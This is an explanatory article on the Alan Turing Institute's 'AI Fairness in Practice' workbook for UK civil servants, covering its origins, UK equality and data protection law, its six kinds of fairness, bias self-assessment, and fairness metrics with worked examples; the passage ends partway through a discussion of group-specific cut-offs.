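# "AI Fairness in Practice", the Alan Turing Institute workbook co-written by Antonella Maia Perini

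## What is the workbook, and what standing does it have in UK government?

*AI Fairness in Practice*, by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, is a training workbook for civil servants on finding and reducing unfair bias in artificial intelligence. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published it in 2023 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in 2024. Public bodies use software that learns patterns from past records to make predictions about people, such as which patients need extra care or which benefit claims look fraudulent. If the records reflect past prejudice against a group, or include too few people from it, the predictions can be wrong more often for that group than for everyone else. No definition of a fair system is universally accepted, and much of the workbook concerns how a team should choose one for its own project.

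The workbook is the fourth of eight in the Turing's AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme. Each volume after the introduction pairs a theme with a public service, such as fairness with healthcare, safety with transport, and accountability with education. Participants read the first part, which covers the concepts and six kinds of fairness, before attending a workshop with four group activities. There is a version for participants and one for facilitators, which adds notes on running the sessions. The facilitator is normally a civil servant who trains colleagues in the same organisation and has the title AI Ethics Champion, but anyone can use the material for free.

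Thirteen people wrote the workbook. Antonella Perini, a research associate at the Turing, is listed fourth in the arXiv copy, after David Leslie, Cami Rincón and Morgan Briggs. In the copy on the Turing's own site, Perini is third and Briggs eleventh, and neither copy includes an explanation for the different order. Only two sections have a named writer, in both cases a regulator, so readers can't credit any passage to Perini alone. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Great Britain, wrote the section on public bodies' equality duty. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, wrote the section on fairness in data protection.

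On the programme's website, the Alan Turing Institute credits Perini with leading its work with outside partners to pilot the programme in public bodies, and with helping to promote it afterwards. Queen Mary University of London's *Report of the Launch of the AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) lists her among three people who represented the team on the launch panel. She also co-wrote the opening volume, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024).

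The Information Commissioner's Office also helped test the activities and reviewed the content, which gives the workbook some standing. Both peer reviewers whom Leslie and colleagues thank worked at the Turing, and one of them, Janis Wong, is also an author.

### From the 2019 guide to the workbook

The Ministry of Justice's blog post *Principles to Practice* (2025) traces this line of guidance to 2018, when Turing researchers began interviewing staff across the ministry about the values a national guide should rest on. That work led to Leslie's "Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety" in 2019, with the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence as partners. The ethics chapter of the UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* summarises Leslie's text and refers readers to the full version.

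In 2021 the National AI Strategy made updating and expanding the 2019 guide a "key action". Leslie's team rewrote the guide as eight workbooks between 2021 and 2023, with money from the Office for AI and a public research council. The Alan Turing Institute also offers the workbooks as eight online modules.

The workbook has official origins, but its authority is less clear. The Ministry of Justice describes the new series as an expansion that the strategy "mandated", while Leslie and colleagues write "recommended". Either way, the instruction was to write new guidance, and it did not oblige any department to follow that guidance.

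### Government guidance since 2023

The Turing's general approach has reached UK government. It rests on what Leslie's team calls process-based governance, in which a project team plans and records its ethical checks at each stage of the work. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process-Based Governance in Action* (2024) is a version of this approach for the Department for Business and Trade. The fairness workbook itself has had less uptake. Three government texts from 2025 discuss fairness in AI, but none cites the workbook when discussing it.

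The first is the AI Playbook, which the UK government (2025) published in February for the whole public sector and which lists the Turing in its acknowledgements. Its short, general section on fairness advises teams to check for bias throughout a project, compare results across groups and combinations of groups, and give people a way to report unfair decisions. It does not explain how to choose between two measures of fairness that disagree. One sentence describes the people who build AI as "bound by the limitations of their contexts and biases", and the workbook has a nearly identical sentence. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because the phrase may come from the 2019 guide. The Playbook cites that guide, under transparency, as the national guidance on AI ethics and safety, even though its replacement had come out more than a year earlier.

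The second text is much closer to the workbook. In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice (2025) released an ethics framework made with the Turing. It has five principles, abbreviated to SAFE-D: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. The Ministry of Justice's *SAFE-D Principles* (2025) divides fairness into bias mitigation, diversity and inclusivity, non-discrimination, and equality. The stronger overlap is under data responsibility, where the headings "Source Integrity & Measurement Accuracy" and "Timeliness & Recency" match two headings in the workbook's chapter on data almost word for word, and the text beneath them is a close paraphrase. Since the Ministry of Justice credits the same collaboration with producing both its own framework and the Turing's series, a common origin seems likelier than copying.

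The Ministry of Justice turns its principles into questions for project teams. Its *Design Phase Activity Booklet* (2025) requires a team to say, at the start of a project, whether the system will work the same for all groups and, if not, why. Its *Development Phase Activity Booklet* (2025) contains yes-or-no questions for later in the project, and the team must give reasons or evidence for each answer. Seven of these questions are about fairness. They include whether each subgroup has a large enough sample and whether the team has dealt with proxies, which are data that stand in for something else, as a postcode can for race. Another is whether the model is free of "all potential feedback loops" that could worsen inequality, and it is hard to see how a careful team could ever answer yes. One question covers calibration across metrics for each group, but none requires the team to choose a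 fairness metric and defend the choice in public, which is the purpose of the workbook's Fairness Position Statement.

The third text, the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, was published in December 2025 and is the current general guidance for the public sector. It comes with a self-assessment tool for recording a team's decisions. The framework now has seven principles, up from three, and the Turing was consulted on it, according to *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog. Its fairness chapter is the fullest of the three texts and names two metrics. Demographic parity means that the share of people who get a given result is the same in every group. Equalised odds compares the true positive rate (the share of people with a condition whom the model correctly flags) and the false positive rate (the share of people without it whom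 the model wrongly flags) across groups. A team flagging fraudulent claims may care most about equal error rates between groups, while one awarding research grants may care more about proportional access. The chapter also suggests publishing fairness metrics through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's public register of algorithmic tools. This would serve a similar purpose to a Fairness Position Statement, though the framework does not use that name.

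Under safety, the UK government refers readers to two Turing texts, the 2019 guide and "AI Safety in Practice", workbook six in the same series. The fairness workbook is not mentioned anywhere, which may be an oversight, or the government's writers may have thought their own chapter was enough. A civil servant who started from the government's main ethics page at the end of 2025 would have found the 2019 guide still on the reading list and no link to the workbook that updated its treatment of fairness. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* gave April 2026 as the planned date for an interactive version of the framework.

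### Discrimination in law

All the texts described so far are advisory, and a department does not break the law by ignoring the workbook. The binding rules come mainly from the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law, both of which the workbook describes.

The Equality Act covers Great Britain and has nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Leslie and colleagues build on three wrongs the Act forbids. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer turns down a qualified applicant for being disabled. Indirect discrimination happens when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The workbook's example is a job advertisement open only to native English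 speakers, which shuts out people of other nationalities however fluent they are. Harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that violates someone's dignity or creates a hostile or offensive environment for them. A modern example would be a public service chatbot that produced racist replies when a customer's name suggested a particular ethnicity.

The workbook's definition of indirect discrimination leaves out a defence that is important in practice. An organisation can defend a rule that disadvantages one group by showing that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This defence is generally not available for direct discrimination, except where the characteristic is age. A reader who relied on the workbook alone could wrongly conclude that any unequal result is unlawful.

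The omission also makes one of the examples less clear. Leslie and colleagues illustrate direct discrimination with a recruitment system that learns from the records of mostly white, male past hires, picks up features that stand in for race and sex, and filters other people out. A British court might well call this indirect discrimination, because the system applies the same criteria to every applicant and those criteria look neutral. The employer could then try to justify it. The right label would depend on how closely the features matched race or sex, so a team with a system like this needs legal advice more than the workbook's guidance.

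Leslie and colleagues derive a minimum standard from the three wrongs. They call it discriminatory non-harm, and it requires teams to do no harm through direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or harassment. It goes further than the Act because it also asks teams to avoid unfairly disadvantaging any "socioeconomic group", and being poor is not a protected characteristic.

### The Public Sector Equality Duty

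The Public Sector Equality Duty, section 149 of the Equality Act, also requires public bodies, whenever they exercise their functions, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and harassment, advance equality of opportunity, and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not. The duty governs how a body reaches a decision, so a body can breach it without discriminating against anyone.

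In its section of the workbook, the Equality and Human Rights Commission applies this to AI. An organisation must consider the likely effects on people with protected characteristics before it goes ahead, and must monitor the actual effects during and after the launch. A contractor that develops or uses AI to deliver a public function must do the same. Evidence can come from other users of similar technology, case law, complaints, or the communities the system will affect. The organisation should not use the system if the evidence points to unlawful discrimination, and must consider how to reduce any disadvantage that falls short of that.

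A public body that skips the first step can lose in court, as South Wales Police did in the Bridges case. From 2017 the force used live facial recognition in public places. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of his five grounds, including the equality duty.

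The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, which it regarded as commercially confidential. The judges understood why, but held that the duty belonged to the police, who could not delegate it to a supplier. They also held that having an officer check each match before anyone approached a member of the public was not enough. The force lost on this ground because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was.

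This is the strongest legal reason for a public body to do something like the workbook's exercises, because they leave a dated record that the team looked for bias and decided what to do about it. However, completing them does not guarantee legal compliance. A completed worksheet about a supplier's system that nobody had tested would have done little to help South Wales Police.

### Socio-economic disadvantage and the wrong duty

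Leslie and colleagues write that the Public Sector Equality Duty requires bodies to consider how to "reduce the inequalities of outcome which result from socio-economic disadvantage". The quoted words come from section 1 of the Equality Act, not from section 149, which sets out the Public Sector Equality Duty. Section 1 creates a separate duty that applies to certain authorities when they make strategic decisions. Ministers brought it into force in Scotland in April 2018 and in Wales in March 2021, but it was not in force in England when the workbook came out. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to bring it into force there, and in 2025 called for evidence on how to do so.

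A Whitehall department reading the workbook in 2023 would therefore have believed it had a legal duty that it did not have. The mistake is in the main text, not in the Commission's own section, which starts on the next page. The UK government's December 2025 framework uses very similar wording to describe what equality is about, but does not attribute it to section 149. Teams still have good reason to look at poverty, because it often goes together with disability or ethnicity. Where it does, a system that works badly for poor people can become a problem under the equality duty.

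### Data protection and automated decisions

Fairness has a different meaning in data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office explains in its section that an organisation should use personal data only in ways that people would reasonably expect, and never in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. A benefits office that fed claimants' medical notes into a fraud model might treat every ethnic group alike and still fail this test, because the claimants did not expect their notes to be used that way.

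The workbook also has a box on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection statute. That article gave people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. There were exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by other legislation. In February 2025 the UK government still wrote in the Playbook that Article 22 "currently prohibits" such decisions. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act four months later, and four new articles, 22A to 22D, replaced Article 22 in February 2026.

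The new rules are looser for most personal data. An organisation may now let a system make significant decisions alone if the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, even if a clerk approved the output without reading it. The tighter restrictions still apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Since the workbook takes its cases from healthcare, its warning remains roughly right for many of the systems it describes, but it is out of date for a system such as a model that checks parking appeals. The UK government's advice is now stricter than the law, because it still advises teams to avoid full automation wherever a decision could significantly affect someone and to have a person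 make the final decision.

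## Where does the workbook tell a team to look for unfairness?

A project team can't wait for everyone to agree on what fairness means before it starts work. Leslie and colleagues note that the English word alone has dozens of meanings, and they look for something most rival views share. Ethical and legal accounts of fairness largely agree that all people have equal moral worth, so people who disagree about how to share out a benefit can still agree that nobody should lose it because of their race or disability. The workbook therefore makes discriminatory non-harm the minimum standard.

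The standard is broader than in the 2019 guide, where it applied to systems that process social or demographic data. It now covers biomedical data too, such as medical scans, which can also include too few people from one group. It also requires buyers to make sure that a supplier can show what it has done about bias.

However, a minimum standard doesn't settle the disagreement over what counts as unfair. The workbook rules out systems that "unfairly disadvantage" a group, so its definition still relies on the disputed word. The six kinds of fairness are meant to give a team something more specific to check.

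### From four kinds of fairness to six

In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, Leslie (2019) divided fairness into four parts. The workbook keeps all four, renames three and adds two.

| Workbook | 2019 guide | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data fairness | Data fairness | Whether the data suit the people and the purpose |
| Application fairness | None | Whether the project's aims are acceptable to the people it affects |
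| Model design and development fairness | Design fairness | Whether the target, the inputs or the learned patterns carry discrimination |
| Metric-based fairness | Outcome fairness | Whether the chosen fairness formulas are lawful, justified and open to view |
| System implementation fairness | Implementation fairness | Whether staff understand the system and use it with care |
| Ecosystem fairness | None | Whether funding, markets and institutions steer AI against disadvantaged groups |

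The change from "outcome fairness" to "metric-based fairness" also narrows the content. In 2019, outcome fairness meant that a system had no discriminatory impact on people's lives, although most of the advice under that heading was about formulas. Metric-based fairness covers only the formulas. The new name is more accurate, because equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment once a doctor has decided what to do with a prediction. But none of the six kinds of fairness is now specifically about what happens to people in the end. The workbook leaves that to the minimum standard and to the monitoring that the Public Sector Equality Duty requires.

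Application fairness concerns whether a system should be built at all. A team could satisfy the four older kinds of fairness and still build something it shouldn't have. Leslie and colleagues give the example of live facial recognition for finding suspects at public events. Even if the software were equally accurate for every ethnic group, people from communities that the police have long watched more closely could reasonably object to it. The 2019 guide allowed for this objection, since Leslie told teams to consider whether a project was ethically permissible, but that was part of a separate set of values, not fairness.

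The same heading covers less obvious problems. A chatbot that replaces a medical helpline may shut out older people who struggle with the app. A system that filters job applications may treat every applicant alike, even though the employer's recruitment habits have already discouraged many people from applying. A model that scores children for risk may lead a social worker to consider only whether to take a child into care, when support at home would have been better for the family. A fairness metric probably wouldn't reveal this last problem, because it compares predictions and the harm comes from not offering the family support.

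Ecosystem fairness concerns causes outside any single project, such as research funding, the commercial aims of suppliers and a lack of diversity among the people who build AI. If funders mostly pay for health apps that need a recent smartphone, people without one will miss out however careful each app's developers are. This is the hardest kind of fairness for a team to act on. Leslie and colleagues describe its aim as the transformation of unjust structures, which is far more than a few civil servants can achieve by a project deadline, and none of the four workshop activities covers it. Research funders and the officials who write procurement rules could do the most about it.

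### Five tests for data

The workbook's five tests for data come from the 2019 guide almost unchanged:

- Representativeness is whether the sample matches the population the system will serve. Having too many records from a disadvantaged group can do harm, as well as having too few.
- Sufficiency is whether there are enough data to capture the differences between people that matter for the decision.
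- Source integrity is whether the data come from reliable and impartial measurement. A model that learns from prejudiced past decisions will treat them as the truth.
- Timeliness is whether the data are recent enough to describe people as they are now.
- Relevance is whether experts in the field have helped to choose the right things to measure.

The team records its judgement on each test in a "Data Factsheet", which it keeps up to date throughout the project.

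In one workshop activity, groups receive cards that describe faulty healthcare systems and match each card with a test. One card describes a system for detecting heart conditions across the UK. Its developers used several decades of records from one small, well-funded hospital in a mostly white suburb. The system makes errors with Black and other minority ethnic patients, and with white patients from cities. According to the facilitator's answer sheet, the data failed the sufficiency test.

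A group that answered "representativeness" would have a better case, since the problem is mainly which patients the hospital sees. A group could also argue for timeliness, since some of the records are old. The choice matters because the obvious remedy for insufficient data is more data, and another million records from the same suburb would leave most of the errors in place. Facilitators are supposed to correct wrong answers, but letting the groups argue would be more useful here.

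### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Model design and development fairness covers the choices a team makes between defining the problem and testing the finished model. Even choices that seem routine can exclude people. In one of the workbook's cases, a model finds people due for cervical screening by searching medical records for "female", so it misses transgender men who still need screening but have changed the sex on their record.

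The best-documented case concerns the target, the quantity a model learns to predict. Leslie and colleagues based it on research in the United States, where health systems ran programmes that gave extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places were expensive, so the health systems used commercial software to score patients. In October 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one of the most widely used products. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the software's inputs, scores and target. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

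If the score had measured need, Black and white patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The researchers then simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

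The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. The hospital treated cost as a measure of need, which was a problem because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues give other reasons why Black patients might receive less care, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

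The software was fair as a predictor of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A team that checked only whether the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups would have found little wrong. This is a strong reason to examine the design separately from the metrics, since comparing predictions with the target can't show whether the target was a bad choice.

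Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost, and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The second model was less useful for anyone mainly trying to control spending, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

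In the workbook's version, hospital administrators decide to develop the model themselves, whereas the model in the study came from a manufacturer. The difference matters because a public body that buys such a product may never learn what the model was trained to predict unless it asks.

### When staff trust the system too much or too little

System implementation fairness concerns the stage when people decide what to do with a prediction. Doctors at the US hospital reviewed the scores, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients who joined the programme. That share was 19.2%, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

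Leslie and colleagues warn of two forms of automation bias, which is the tendency to defer to a machine. Over-reliance means missing the system's mistakes because one assumes it is right. In the workbook's pathology case, a system for finding tumours in images of tissue had learned to treat fat as a sign that no tumour was present. Several clinicians accepted its confident all-clear even when there was some evidence of a tumour. Over-compliance means following the system against one's own judgement. In another case, family doctors used a system that checked patients' speech for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its developers had built it using recordings of native English speakers, mostly from one region, and it gave false alarms when doctors used it across the country. Many doctors deferred to it even when patients had done well on tests of memory and concentration.

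The opposite error is distrust of automation. In the workbook's breast-cancer case, some clinicians rejected a system's warnings of very early cancer because they couldn't see or confirm the disease themselves.

Only the Alzheimer's case is clearly about fairness, because the false alarms occurred when people had other accents or ways of speaking. The pathology and breast-cancer cases don't mention any group that fares worse than another, and a team could reasonably treat both as safety problems.

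Recent research supports the concern about automation bias. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using diagnostic software were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The advice was simulated, so these figures may not apply directly to hospitals, but the radiologists were reading mammograms, as in the workbook's breast-cancer case, and they trusted the advice too much. The workbook's remedy for distrust is a course that covers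 the system's reliability and advantages, but a team that overemphasized these could cause over-reliance.

Training is also the remedy in the pathology case. Leslie and colleagues describe a rigorous new programme for the clinicians but don't mention anyone repairing the model, which caused the errors. Warnings alone may not do much. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells, sometimes with wrong advice from a simulated system. On the images where the advice was wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, against 35% for those without a warning and 4% for people working unaided. The warning helped more in a second phase, where the error rates on similar images were 15% with it and 24% without. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that a team should fix a known fault before relying on staff to catch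 it.

### The bias self-assessment

In the bias self-assessment, the team turns all this into a written plan, starting from a list of 39 biases in Appendix B of the workbook. Three are "world" biases, such as structural racism, which exist before the project begins. Six are data biases, such as missing data, and six are ecosystem biases, such as excluding disadvantaged groups from decisions about AI. Eight are cognitive biases, such as looking only for evidence that confirms what one already believes. The other 16 are design biases, which include deployment biases such as automation bias. For each bias, the Alan Turing Institute's copy of the workbook has a chart showing the stages where it matters most and the kinds of fairness it affects.

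In three steps, the team reads about the biases relevant to each stage, considers which could affect its project, and writes down what it will do about each. The 2019 version also had three steps, but the team began by identifying which kinds of fairness applied at a given stage. The longer list gives people more specific prompts, though some entries have little to do with discrimination. Optimism bias, for instance, is mostly about underestimating how long a project will take.

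The workbook divides a project into twelve stages:

1. Project planning
2. Problem formulation
3. Data extraction or procurement
4. Data analysis
5. Preprocessing and feature engineering (preparing the data and choosing the inputs)
6. Model selection and training
7. Model testing and validation
8. Model reporting
9. System implementation
10. User training
11. System use and monitoring
12. Model updating or deprovisioning (withdrawing the model from use)

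The team first completes the plan during project planning, then revisits it at each relevant stage and updates it after every round of the stakeholder impact assessment. In this separate exercise, the team examines how the project could affect people and consults them.

The template has space at the top for the project's name, the date and the team members involved. Below are four columns. A team working on the healthcare-cost model might have filled in one row like this:

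| AI lifecycle stage | Bias | Category | Risk mitigation action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Label choice bias | Design bias | Predict the number of chronic conditions that will flare up next year, not the cost of care. Before launch, compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score are. |

This row would have prompted the right question early, when the target was still easy to change. But even with a famous case, it isn't obvious which bias to enter. The workbook defines label choice bias as using a target that means different things to different people. The case better fits its definition of measurement bias, failing to measure something fairly across groups. However, the chart for measurement bias highlights data analysis and preprocessing, which come after the team has chosen its target. A team that looked only at the highlighted stages could find the most useful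 warning too late.

### What the template leaves out

The template has no column for severity. A bias that keeps thousands of sick people out of a programme and one that slightly delays a report each get one row, so a team with 20 rows and little time has no guidance on where to start.

The fairness plan has no column for an owner either. The names at the top show who took part, but not who has to retrain the model or by when. The 2019 guide was better on this point, because Leslie told managers to map which team members were involved at each stage so that the lines of accountability were clear. A team could assign the work in the series' separate workbook on accountability, but someone reading only the fairness plan wouldn't know who was responsible.

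The template's most serious gap is that it sets no threshold for stopping the project. A team could discover that Black patients were 26.3% sicker than white patients with the same score, write "monitor the difference" in the last column, and launch with every box filled in. The template leaves out the Equality and Human Rights Commission's rule against using a system that is likely to discriminate unlawfully, and the Commission's advice that unforeseen harm after launch may be a reason to stop. A team could easily add its own limit, such as the largest difference in illness it would accept between groups with the same score, and should do so before seeing any results.

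The team also assesses its own work. The list of 39 biases includes self-assessment bias, the tendency to judge one's own abilities too favourably. The chart for this bias highlights project planning, when the team first fills in the plan, as the stage where it matters most. The template has no space for a reviewer from outside the team.

Leslie and colleagues give a partial answer in the template's sample row, which is about historical bias and calls for a stakeholder impact assessment in partnership with the communities affected. Since the team must update the plan after each round, outsiders get more than one chance to point out something it has missed. They might well have helped with the healthcare-cost model. Patients could have explained that they put off appointments because they couldn't take time off work, a good clue that low spending didn't mean good health. But the team would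 have needed to tell them that cost was the target, and it would still have been free to ignore their answer.

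## How should a team choose a fairness metric?

Even a model with a sensible target makes mistakes, and the team has to decide how those mistakes should fall on different groups. A fairness metric is a formula for checking whether the mistakes fall that way. Leslie and colleagues describe six metrics in words but leave out the formulas, though the formulas make it easier to see where the metrics differ.

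The formulas use the example of a model that flags patients who may have a serious condition. Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient, Y = 1 means the patient has the condition, and A is the patient's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) is the probability that the model flags a patient who has the condition.

- Demographic parity: the model flags the same share of every group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
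- Equalised odds: the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both the same in every group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- True positive rate parity: only the true positive rate has to match. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Positive predictive value parity: a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).
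- Individual fairness: similar people get similar results. D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′), where d is how different two people are and D is how different their results are.
- Counterfactual fairness: a person would have got the same result as a member of another group. P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x), where X is everything else about the person and A←a′ means changing the group to a′.

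Individual fairness requires someone to decide which people count as similar. The formula comes from a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and it allows almost any choice of d, the measure of how different two people are. If d compares photographs of a rash, two patients with the same disease can come out as very different, because a rash that looks red on light skin may look brown or purple on dark skin.

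Counterfactual fairness needs even more theory. Its inventors, Kusner and colleagues, based it on Judea Pearl's causal models, as *How I Would have been Differently Treated* explains, so a team must work out what else would have changed if the person had belonged to another group. The workbook gives a simpler version, in which two patients who differ only in their group get the same diagnosis, but this can lead to worse diagnoses. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that heart disease can present differently in women and men, so a model may do better if it takes sex into account.

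Leslie and colleagues also describe true positive rate parity as making the model equally accurate for each group, which is imprecise. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, including the healthy ones. If 100 of 5,000 patients have a condition, a model that never flags anyone is 98% accurate but has a true positive rate of zero.

### The skin-diagnosis case with numbers

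In one workshop activity, participants choose a metric for a system that helps family doctors diagnose 20 common skin conditions from photographs and case notes. It also flags patients who may have a high-risk condition, such as skin cancer, so that the doctor can refer them to a dermatologist. Dermatologists are in short supply, so unnecessary referrals hold up treatment for people who need it. The workbook has no figures for this case, so here is an invented set of test results:

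| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Have a high-risk condition | 500 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Missed | 50 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 450 | 490 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Referral rate | 18% | 11.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 15.5% |

Equalised odds and true positive rate parity both hold exactly, but the other two group metrics fail. Half of the flagged white patients don't have a high-risk condition, compared with more than five in six of the flagged Black patients. This happens because the condition is rarer among the Black patients. The model wrongly flags one in ten healthy patients in both groups, and the Black group has far more healthy patients for every ill one than the white group does.

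The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general rule in 2017, in a paper on software that predicts reoffending. If p is the share of a group with the condition, the correctly flagged patients make up p × TPR of the group and the wrongly flagged ones make up (1 − p) × FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

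For Black patients, p is 0.02. To raise their PPV to 50% while still finding 90% of cases, the model would need a false positive rate of 0.0204 × 1 × 0.9, or about 1.8%, which would reduce false alarms from 490 to 90. A stricter cut-off wouldn't achieve this, because it would normally miss more ill people. The model would have to become much better at telling ill Black patients from healthy ones. Equalised odds would then fail, because the false positive rate for white patients would still be 10%.

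The team could also equalise PPV by making the model worse for white patients. If it wrongly flagged 2,450 of them instead of 450, their PPV would fall to 15.5% as well. Nobody would benefit, and dermatologists would have 2,000 more healthy people to see.

Demographic parity fits this case badly. To refer 18% of Black patients, the model would have to flag another 320, at most ten of whom have a high-risk condition. Referral rates alone can't show whether a gap comes from bias or from a real difference in illness. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring only "unjustified" disparities, such as a hiring gap between similarly qualified people.

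The formula shows that a useful model can satisfy both equalised odds and PPV parity if the condition is equally common in both groups or if there are no false alarms. Ruf and Boutharouite (2020) therefore go slightly too far in *Getting Fairness Right* when they write that researchers have shown fairness metrics to be mutually exclusive. Still, neither exception is likely in a family doctor's surgery. Leslie and colleagues warn that these two metrics can clash, but without an example a team might not realise how large the gap can be.

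### Choosing the groups

Suppose that 80 of the 100 Black patients with a high-risk condition have lighter skin and 20 have darker skin. The model finds 76 of the 80, which is 95%, but only 14 of the 20, which is 70%. In total it finds 90 of the 100, so the test by ethnic group shows nothing wrong. Patients with darker skin are a fifth of the cases but six of the ten that the model misses.

The same problem arises in the workbook's case. The developers had tested the system for equal performance across ethnic groups, but clinicians in a later pilot reported that it often misdiagnosed people with dark skin. The developers then added more images of darker skin and compared error rates by skin type instead of ethnicity. Checking both would be safer, because patients can fare differently by ethnicity for reasons other than skin tone, such as how fully doctors have recorded their symptoms.

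Smaller groups also give less certain results. With 14 cases found out of 20, the true rate for darker skin could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. If the team also split those 20 patients by sex and age, some groups might have only two or three people. To measure a rate of around 90% to within five percentage points, the team would need about 140 confirmed cases in each group. If 2% of patients have a high-risk condition, it would have to test about 7,000 people per group, unless it can add confirmed cases from specialist clinics.

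All these rates also depend on the diagnoses being right. The developers trained the model on 30,000 cases that 25 dermatologists had diagnosed. If those dermatologists had missed some cancers on dark skin, a model that repeated their mistakes would look accurate. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call metrics with this weakness "bias preserving". Kelly-Lyth (2023) explains in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that a metric is bias preserving if a perfect prediction of the existing data would satisfy it. Equalised odds and PPV parity both meet this definition. The team could check a sample of the diagnoses against biopsies.

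### The workbook's criteria

Leslie and colleagues want the team to choose a metric that is lawful, with expert advice where needed, and that suits the particular use. It must also be technically feasible, since some methods of improving fairness change the data, while others change the training or the finished predictions. The team needs reliable data on protected characteristics, which it may not have, and should consider people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

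These considerations are sensible, but they aren't a procedure for choosing a metric. The workbook doesn't rank them, and it has nothing like the Aequitas toolkit's "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a metric. The facilitator's notes for the skin case don't give a model answer either. Participants choose according to their "moral positioning" and technical capacity.

Choosing a metric is easier in the skin cancer case because one error is clearly worse. A missed cancer can kill, while an unnecessary referral takes up an appointment and causes some worry. True positive rate parity by skin type is therefore a good main metric. It also needs a minimum rate, since a model that found only 40% of cancers in every group would achieve parity. The team should still watch the false positive rate, because unnecessary referrals take appointments that other patients need.

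### Can a team use a different cut-off for each group?

Suppose the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and flags anyone who scores 50 or more. The quickest way to find more high-risk conditions on dark skin would be to lower the cut-off for dark-skinned patients, say to 35. A dark-skinned patient with a score of 40 would then see a specialist, and a white patient with the same score would not. If that white patient had cancer, they could argue that the health service had treated them less favourably because of their race, which includes colour under the Equality Act.

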